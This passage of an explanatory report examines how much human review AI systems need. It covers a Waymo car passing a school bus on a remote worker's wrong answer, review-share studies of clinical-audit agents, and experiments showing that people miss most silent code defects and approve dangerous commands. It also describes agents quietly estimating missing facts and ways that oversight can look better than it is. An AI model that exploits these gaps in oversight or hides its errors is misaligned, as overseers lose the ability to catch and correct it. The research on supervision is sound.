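Every company assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas, that casts doubt on those assurances.

Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Texas stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. State law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop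 arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, most of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office asked whether the worker held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The worker's location makes a missing licence unlikely, because Waymo's workers without US licences are abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second would not easily explain the answer, since the car was standing still and the arms stayed out the whole time. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but on the facts so far it looks like an ordinary human mistake.

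It also points to a gap in the companies' assurance. Waymo's software is designed to reject a suggested path that is unsafe, for example because a cyclist is in it. In Austin, the worker supplied a fact that the software had requested because it needed help with it. The lane ahead may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. An onboard check protects against bad advice only when the software can assess the advice independently, and in those cases it often needed less help to begin with.

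Like the hospital's program B, the car correctly signalled uncertainty, but the worker who responded gave the wrong answer. A request rate would have counted this as one brief request, the same as a request to check for a dirty seat. To learn how much safety depends on the workers, one would also need to know how often the cars send requests that affect safety and how often workers answer them wrongly.

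### What Waymo's staffing figures can show

Without a published rate, outsiders can at best estimate one from staffing. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

A week has 10,080 minutes, so 70 workers provide 705,600 minutes of work. If each request took one minute and the workers were never idle, they could handle 705,600 requests a week, or one for every 5.7 miles. The general formula is:

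miles between requests = 5.7 × minutes per request ÷ share of time that workers are busy

The result depends heavily on the last two quantities, and neither is public. The last column below uses Waymo's average of about ten miles per ride, including the miles cars drive empty.

| Time per request | Share of time busy | Miles between requests | Requests per 100 rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100% | 0.9 | 1,058 |
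| 1 minute | 100% | 5.7 | 176 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 11 | 88 |
| 1 minute | 10% | 57 | 18 |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 283 | 4 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 300, and the staffing figures are consistent with both. Waymo wrote that a typical interaction lasts only seconds, which would raise the ceiling well above one request every 5.7 miles. The real rate is below the ceiling because a company has to staff for its busiest hours and keep some workers free to answer cars within seconds, and because Waymo's 70 people include the specialists who handle crashes. The size of the gap is unknown. The staffing figures also set no floor, because 70 people could be waiting for requests that rarely come.

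The ceiling also applies only to requests that take up a worker's time. If cars resolve most requests before anyone looks at them, they could send even more.

Senator Markey's letter to Waymo cites a 2021 news story in which a former remote operator at the company recalled intervening about 30 times a day. If each of today's workers handled 30 requests in an eight-hour shift, Waymo's fleet would generate about 6,300 a day, or one every 91 miles. This estimate is only illustrative because it relies on one anonymous person's memory of an older system. Markey contrasts the same recollection with the 21 disengagements that Waymo reported over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, and finds the discrepancy hard to explain. The two figures may count different things, since advice to a car that kept driving itself was not a disengagement.

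The uncertainty affects safety as well as cost. If workers answered one request in a thousand wrongly, they would give about 700 wrong answers a week at one request every 5.7 miles, or 14 at one every 283 miles. Most would probably be harmless, but a few might resemble the one in Austin.

Staffing figures directly measure how much labour Waymo keeps available. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of remote work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the cars travel. A taxi driver averaging 20 mph covers 20 miles in an hour. So whatever the request rate is, remote assistance at Waymo takes a small fraction of the labour that driving would, and claims that people at screens secretly drive the cars don't fit these numbers. If Waymo published the same figures every quarter, readers could also see whether its remote labour per mile was falling, as its claim about requests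 would suggest.

### Rules for remote workers

Legislators have so far concentrated on who the workers are and where they work. In May 2026, members of the US House of Representatives released the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that includes a national framework for driverless trucks. Remote drivers of trucks would need to be qualified and licensed, and time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time under the federal limits on working hours, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That could affect Aurora's 12-hour shifts, depending on whether waiting for a request counts as monitoring. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes the requirement that remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers all work from the United States or its territories. The Department of Transportation would have two years to finalise the standards,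 according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. The framework covers commercial trucks, so it would not apply to Waymo's robotaxi workers in the Philippines.

Some companies are already advertising their compliance on where remote assistants are based. Guthrie (2026), in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, reported the trucking company's choice in August. Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a robotaxi bill in July, but it addresses a different problem. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), the bill aims to set national standards to stop autonomous vehicles from obstructing emergency crews.

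California's new rules are more detailed. A remote driver needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean record, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence and a certificate from the company for each type of request. The rule for assistants doesn't specify which country must issue the licence, so a Philippine one might satisfy it. Assistants must also be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from first responders. Companies now have to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, the DMV announced in April.

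The rules come closest to requiring companies to disclose the withheld rate in two places. A company's safety case must state the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and several companies left the maximum out of their replies to Markey. The company must also describe to the department how it decides how many assistants have to be available at a given time. Waymo bases that decision on its records of how often cars ask for help, so an honest description would come close to revealing the rate. But the rule only requires a description of the process, and a company could probably comply without giving any numbers.

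## How much checking an AI agent's work needs to reach a target reliability

Robotaxi companies do not publish their request rates, but researchers have started to publish a comparable figure, the review share, for AI agents that do office work such as reading patient records or financial filings. These agents usually finish a case before anyone looks at it, so supervising them mostly means reading their results. The amount of work depends on how many results can safely go unread.

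### Why accuracy does not settle the review share

Two agents with the same accuracy, like the hospital's programs A and B, can need very different amounts of review. Suppose each gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the owner wants 950 right, and reviewers fix every error they read. If the first agent's stated confidence doesn't help predict its errors, reviewers have to read about 750 cases to find 150 errors. If the second agent's 200 errors are all among its 300 least confident answers, reviewers have to read only about 225 of those answers.

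Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found a similar contrast in six kinds of financial document work, including extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling balances. Each tool had a plain version that just did the task and a second version that also had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline to answer when the document didn't support one. The plain versions were slightly more accurate, at 96.2% compared with 94.8%. But to leave no more than 1% of the output wrong after review, all of their output needed checking, compared with only 49% for the second versions.

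The 100% figure is partly a convention, because Ahuja assumes that reviewers have no basis for skipping any output that lacks a stated confidence. If reviewers catch every error in what they read, checking a random 74% of the output would on average reduce an error rate of 3.8% to 1%. That is still much more than the 49% needed with the other tools, which were no more accurate.

### The formula and the risk–coverage curve

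*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete method for measuring the review share. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of its authors work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. In the arrangement they tested, an agent finishes a case and reports its confidence, and a fixed rule either accepts the result or sends it to a reviewer.

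Under such a rule, a case can end correctly in two ways. The rule accepts a share c of the results unchecked, and a fraction a of those are right. Reviewers handle the remaining share, 1 − c, and a fraction h of those cases come out right. Adding the two gives the reliability R of the agent and its reviewers together:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The review share is 1 − c. Rearranging the formula gives:

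review share = (R − a) ÷ (h − a)

If results accepted without review are right 85% of the time and reviewed results are right 95% of the time, reviewers have to check half the cases to reach 90% overall. The agent's test score usually can't replace the 85% figure in this calculation, because the test score covers all cases, while the 85% covers only accepted ones and changes with the confidence threshold for acceptance. A higher threshold lets fewer results through, and if the agent's confidence is informative, a larger share of them are right.

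A risk–coverage curve shows this relationship by plotting risk, the error rate among accepted cases (1 − a), against coverage, the share of cases accepted (c). At full coverage, risk is the agent's ordinary error rate. As coverage falls, risk also falls if the confidence scores help distinguish correct work from errors, and otherwise stays flat. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the statistical tools for deciding which cases to accept as mature and cites work on them from 2017. READY adds the reviewers' own success rate and a test of the whole arrangement on new cases.

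The confidence figures can help decide which cases to escalate as long as riskier cases get lower figures, even if they are inaccurate as probabilities. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the average risk along the curve was 0.019, compared with 0.145 when cases were escalated at random, even though the stated confidence differed from the true success rate by about 13 percentage points on average.

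The formula covers reviewing finished work. If a person interrupts an agent halfway, the agent acts differently afterwards, so saved runs can't show how the case would have ended. Chatrath and colleagues extend their method to this kind of supervision in theory but leave the testing for later.

### Testing a threshold on clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, which are questions about a patient's past care. One example is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), follow the later readings and apply the clinical standard. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and gives its confidence as a percentage.

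The researchers then took these steps for each system:

1. They used 375 cases, drawn at random, to choose a confidence threshold and kept the other 375 for testing it.
2. On the first half, they looked for the threshold with the smallest review share that still gave an estimated reliability of 81%, five points above their target of 76%.
3. They froze that threshold, applied it to the second half and calculated R.
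4. They calculated a lower confidence bound for R. The system qualified only if the bound was also at least 76%.

The threshold that looks best on any set of cases does so partly by chance, and the five-point margin and the second half both guard against this. When the researchers repeated the procedure for 31 targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

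The lower bound allows for luck in the second half. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the threshold accepted 264 of the 375 test cases, and about 221 of those (84%) were right. A slightly worse system could have scored the same by chance, so the bound uses the accuracy at which a score that good would occur only 5% of the time, here 79.5%. Replacing *a* with that figure gives 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.826, so Sonnet 5 qualified easily.

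### Two systems with the same score

Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5's confidence was more informative. Among the half of its verdicts that each system was most confident in, Sonnet 5 was wrong 16.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 20.8%. The table shows the results for the second half of the cases, assuming that reviewers get 90% of their cases right and spend ten minutes on each. The accuracy of accepted cases is calculated from the other figures.

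| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (first half) | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Review share | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of accepted cases | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Reviewer hours per 1,000 cases | 49 | 65 |

The formula gives a reliability of 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856 for Sonnet 5 and 0.608 × 0.781 + 0.392 × 0.9 = 0.828 for GPT-5.4. A hospital comparing their test scores would see no difference, but it would need 16 more hours of review per 1,000 audits with GPT-5.4. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 167 hours.

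By the same formula, reviewers picking cases at random would have had to read about 49% of Sonnet 5's audits and 48% of GPT-5.4's to reach 81% on the first half. By this estimate, using the stated confidence to pick cases reduced the number they had to read by about 19 in 100 for Sonnet 5 and about nine in 100 for GPT-5.4.

The size of the gap depends on the target, however, so a review share published for a single target can make two systems look alike or far apart. Without the margin, the thresholds for 76% would have sent 12.0% of Sonnet 5's audits and 12.5% of GPT-5.4's to reviewers. For a target of 80%, with the margin, the shares were 41.6% and 59.2%.

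The tie in accuracy was also partly luck. On the second half, Sonnet 5 got about 75% right and GPT-5.4 about 69%, judging by the results for each type of verdict. The thresholds came from the half where the two were tied, so the difference in review share probably does reflect their confidence, but the difference in final reliability is partly due to accuracy.

Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The measure of separation was how often a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the systems scored between 56% and 71%, so even the best signal was modest. With 29.6% of Sonnet 5's audits reviewed, about 144 of every 1,000 would still be wrong, including about 115 that nobody had read.

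### GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen

At the 76% target, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had the lowest review share, 10.9%, and was the only system that failed to qualify. Its reliability on the test cases was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target. Reviewers would see so few cases that even if they had got every one right, the bound would have been only about 74%, still too low to qualify.

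GLM-5.2 scored 75.7% on the first half, level with the best systems, but only about 71% on the second, so a threshold that suited the first half was too lenient for the second. With a margin of 7.5 points, it would have qualified, at a review share of 32.0%. A developer who set the threshold and measured the review share on the same cases could have published a share about a third of what safe use required.

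Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only when 100% of its cases went to reviewers, which left the agent nothing to decide. Its stated confidence took only five different values, so the owner had few possible thresholds and therefore few review shares to choose from. None short of full review reached 81% on the first half.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have needed a reviewer for every case. The threshold chosen for a lower target, 71%, sent 33.6% of the test cases to reviewers and produced a reliability of 83.8%, with a lower bound of 80.8%, so it would have passed the 76% test. The researchers couldn't switch to that threshold after seeing the results without defeating the purpose of the held-out cases, but a new test with new cases might well show that about a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases need review.

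Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus had the most informative confidence of the 16 systems, yet its review share was 61.9%. MiniMax-M3 was equally accurate on the first half and had less informative confidence, but its review share was only 33.9%. The difference again comes from the spacing of the thresholds. The most lenient threshold that satisfied the rule for Qwen gave a reliability of 87.4%, 11 points above the target. At ten minutes a case, Qwen would need 103 hours of review per 1,000 audits, compared with 57 for MiniMax. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

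### The reviewers' success rate was an assumption

No clinician reviewed cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would be correct, and they describe every result as conditional on that assumption. Because accepted cases were also never more than 90% correct at any threshold, no mix of accepted and reviewed cases could exceed 90%.

They repeated the whole procedure with other values of h. The hours again assume ten minutes per case.

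| Reviewed cases that come out right | Sonnet 5: review share | Hours per 1,000 | GPT-5.4: review share | Hours per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 69 | 68.8% | 115 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49 | 49.9% | 83 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 49 | 39.2% | 65 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 43 | 29.3% | 49 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 43 | 27.2% | 45 |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems take nearly the same time to supervise. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 takes 46 more hours per 1,000 audits than the other, and nine of the 16 systems have no acceptable threshold short of full review. The margin makes this last result worse than it needs to be, because the rule requires 81% on the first half, which these reviewers can't reach even by reading everything.

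The success rate h is not the same as the catch rate, because many of the cases sent to reviewers are right to begin with. If reviewers leave correct verdicts alone and fix every error they catch, then:

h = 1 − (share of reviewed cases that are wrong) × (1 − catch rate)

About 45% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that went to review on the second half were wrong. Clinicians would have to catch about 78% of those errors to get 90% of the reviewed cases right, and about 56% to get 80% right. These figures don't show whether clinicians do that well in practice, but the reviewed cases are probably harder than average, since the agent's confidence in them was lower.

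Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest h at which each frozen threshold would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. This minimum may be more useful to a hospital, which can measure its own reviewers against it. It also separates what the developer can establish from what depends on the deployer's staff.

### What else changes the review share

How much review an agent needs depends greatly on how success is defined. In the main results, a case counted as a success if the verdict was right. A stricter version also required that the agent reach the verdict without a disqualifying fault in its procedure. About 22% of runs had such a fault. Under the stricter definition, Sonnet 5's review share rose from 29.6% to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 46.9%, while two other Gemini models went from about 38% to 100%.

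The rule for choosing which cases people review also affects how much review is needed. For comparison, the researchers sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review and applied a confidence threshold only to the rest. Over all systems and targets, this required slightly less review on average, 48.9% against 53.0%, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. "Indeterminate" verdicts were wrong about half the time, so the type of verdict was a useful warning sign. For Gemini 3.1 Pro at the 76% target, this rule reduced the review share from 100% to 52.8%. *Careful Judge* (2026) reports a similarly large effect in a different task. With a 5% limit on errors, the share of cases referred to people ranged from 50.8% to 95.3%, depending on the method.

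Evidence in the record of a run may be a better warning sign than an agent's own confidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but a problem was flagged in only 31%. They suggest that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of these failures. Because they studied only failed runs, their figures don't show how often such a judge would also send good work to reviewers.

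A high review share can also mean that nobody has tested the system enough. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied answers to questions about financial reports, which a second AI program scored before release. Experts first judged a sample of the answers. The method then released further answers without review only if the experts' judgments indicated, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate among released answers would be at most 5%. As the experts judged more of the sample, the share of answers left for people to review fell from 97.5% to 75.83%, although the AI system had not changed.

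Cho and Sun also prove that the number of expert judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. Other things being equal, a system one point below the limit needs about four times as many judgments as a system two points below it. The evidence is valid only while the system stays the same, so an update may require new judgments.

Their target is stricter than READY's in one respect, because it limits errors among the answers that nobody reads. READY's target covers all cases together, so good reviewers can make up for poor unchecked work. About 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that READY accepted were wrong, far above a 5% limit. A patient whose audit nobody read would care more about that 16% than about the overall reliability of 85.6%.

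### The cost of redoing rejected work

When a reviewer rejects an agent's result, the task still isn't done. READY combines review and any correction into a single cost per case, so it doesn't show the cost of correction separately, though that can be larger than the cost of review.

An early attempt to count both came from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations and modelled an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the draft and does the whole task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough:

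expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − share of drafts accepted) × expert's time for the task

On 220 of these tasks, an expert working alone took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a draft took 109. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, of which 246 are spent redoing drafts. So GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who used it this way would have been only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. An expert using the older GPT-4o would have been slower than one working alone.

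The assumption that every losing draft needs a complete redo is too pessimistic. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar". But the formula also assumes that reviewers never miss a bad draft, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, replaces the assumption that every failed draft needs a full redo with a range. If fixing a failed draft takes no time, the expected time is the 113.5 minutes of generating and reviewing, and the expert is 3.56 times as fast as without AI. If every failed draft needs a full redo, the expert is 1.12 times as fast, which is OpenAI's figure. Better drafts can't raise the speedup above 3.56 as long as somebody spends 109 minutes reading each one.

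*ACEM* (2026), a cost model for AI agents in software development, calculates the cost of rework by multiplying the rejection rate, the hours per rejected output and the reviewer's hourly cost. The same approach can add correction time to the clinical-audit figures. Suppose correcting a wrong verdict takes half an hour on top of the ten-minute check. At an h of 90%, reviewers would correct about 104 of every 1,000 Sonnet 5 audits and 134 of GPT-5.4's. Human time would rise from 49 to about 101 hours for Sonnet 5 and from 65 to about 132 for GPT-5.4, so corrections would take slightly more time than checking.

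A low total is not always a good sign. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) divides the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the code, and calls the result the "Verification Tax". The paper points out that a team can lower this ratio by skipping tests or approving code without reading it.

Lijo also estimates when an owner could reasonably stop checking. In the example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up ten hours later. Checking saves time as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that level, the owner would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

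## How people supervise AI agents in practice

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a success rate for their reviewers. Other researchers have used surveys, usage records and experiments to study what people do when they supervise agents. The surveys and records mostly describe supervision by experienced people. Only the experiments measure what share of errors people catch, because the researchers know where the errors are.

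### What developers build in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. It reports that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation. The survey questions behind both figures were narrower than these descriptions suggest.

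The 68% comes from 60 answers to a question about how many steps "can execute autonomously until user input is required". The builders described a limit, and nobody counted how often people stepped in. An agent with a limit of ten steps may usually finish in three. The "user" could also be another program, as it was for about 8% of the systems.

The 74% is based on answers from 31 builders, who were asked to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. Twenty-three ticked at least one human method, but they were not asked which method they relied on most. The human methods included expert review and manual red teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses, which people can do before release). About half of the 31 also used a language model as a judge.

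In one company covered by the researchers' 20 interviews, an agent suggests repairs to a live system and engineers approve them before anything runs. Teams that used a language model to grade answers sent experts the answers graded with low confidence, along with a random sample of those graded with high confidence. The review share is based on this arrangement, and the random sample lets a team estimate how many errors it accepts without review.

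Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is good evidence that many teams in 2025 deliberately limited their agents so that people could check them, but it has no data on how well people did this checking.

### What Anthropic's usage records contain

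Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is closer to a record of what people do. It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the company's public API, through which customers run their own agents. Researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API they could see only separate tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message), and they sampled nearly a million of these. They could not read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them.

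| Measure in Claude Code | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 in August 2025 | 3.3 in December 2025 |
| Sessions on full auto-approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with around 10 sessions | About 9% for more experienced users |

Full auto-approval means the agent acts without asking for permission. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

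Only the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions was reported with any information about results. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, so greater reliability is a plausible reason for the fall. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only those hardest tasks, while the average number of interventions apparently covers all sessions. The staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions or changed the kind of work they handed over.

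On the API, people seemed to be less involved in complex work than in simple work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. They also leave out any review of the finished work that a customer's staff may do where Anthropic cannot see it.

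### Why auto-approval and interruptions can rise together

Experienced users more often let the agent act without permission, but they also interrupt it more often, so the figures seem at first to conflict on how much these users supervise it.

This is partly because of how Claude Code handles permissions. At the time of the study, it asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. A user who sees a bad action in a permission prompt can refuse it without interrupting. With auto-approval on, there are no prompts to refuse, so the user can stop the agent mid-turn only by interrupting, and the same objection is counted as an interruption instead of a refusal.

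This switch could even account for the whole increase. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If a fifth of turns run on auto-approval, users interrupt 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of all turns. If two-fifths do, they interrupt 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. This matches the published rise, even though users stay equally watchful within each mode. I chose the rates to fit, and the real difference between the modes may be smaller. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would also lead to more interruptions.

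Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions could happen even with a perfectly reliable agent, because users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

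The interruption rate also leaves out users' answers to the agent's questions, which are interventions too. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches.

Turns are also an awkward unit because their lengths vary so much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. An interruption counts the same in a 45-second turn as in a 45-minute one, though the user may have been watching for much longer in the 45-minute turn.

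How much supervision the agent needed depends on how many serious mistakes it made, including in the turns that nobody interrupted. Neither the auto-approval rate nor the interruption rate counts those mistakes, so neither measures how much supervision was needed.

A change to the product can also alter the record of supervision without any change in the underlying model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August. In this mode, Claude doesn't ask the user to approve actions. Instead, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each one and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Some of that increase may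 be because people have less to do, since the classifier takes over part of the checking. But a comparison of intervention rates from before and after the switch would show a huge apparent improvement, as Apple's disengagement report did when the company changed what it counted.

### How many defects people found in a coding agent's work

In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues reported an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, edit it, try it on examples and ask the agent about it. In two of the tasks the code was correct, and in two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told participants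 that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks, so most of the misses were not due to people skipping the review. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognise that it showed a defect.

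Participants' confidence did not track whether they had found the defect, probably because people feel surer of code when it passes a generic check, even if they have not tested the requirement it breaks. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They then saw their results, and in the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. When they missed one, their average confidence was still 3.94.

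Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it, although the longer figure includes the time spent on the repair. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

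Participants' attention may also have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

These were small laboratory tasks, and one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the work mattered. In real projects, people may have more reason to be careful, but they also have much more code to read.

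### Checking an agent that uses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that uses a web browser to look things up or place orders. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. All of them had access to the agent's record of its steps, but many found it long and repetitive.

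The second study tested shorter summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

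For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the old one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two answers in 48. The improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, as calculated from the published averages.

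When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. They also found errors somewhat faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. With so few participants, all of these effects are uncertain. Still, a developer who measured only review time and users' confidence would have concluded that the new interface had improved supervision, even though it had not changed the share of errors that participants caught.

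### Approving one command after another

The lowest catch rate comes from a study that Anthropic commissioned before it made auto mode the default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding project in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

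The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 that it allowed, testers had refused six. If Anthropic had kept human approval on top of the classifier, and people had behaved as they did in the test, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. (People might pay more attention if they saw far fewer prompts.)

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. However, the result fits what is known about approval fatigue and the behaviour of Claude Code's users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. That percentage would be weak evidence alone, since most of the actions are probably safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts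 don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What a low intervention rate can mean

The number of errors that people stop is the number of errors the system makes multiplied by the catch rate. A developer who publishes only the product of the two leaves readers unable to work out either. Suppose two agents each carry out 10,000 actions:

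| | Unreliable agent, inattentive operator | Reliable agent, attentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 100 | 17 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 80% |
| Errors stopped | 14 | 14 |
| Errors missed | 86 | 3 |

Both developers could truthfully report 14 interventions per 10,000 actions. Their systems would look equally good to a buyer, even though one does nearly 30 times as much unnoticed damage.

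Time spent on supervision can mislead in the same direction. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent about half as long on the tasks where they missed the defect. If a developer estimated the supervision burden from the time users spend, careless users would make that burden look smaller. California's disengagement reports had the same fault. An intervention rate is therefore hard to use in a supervision statement without a catch rate.

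### Less attention, or better attention?

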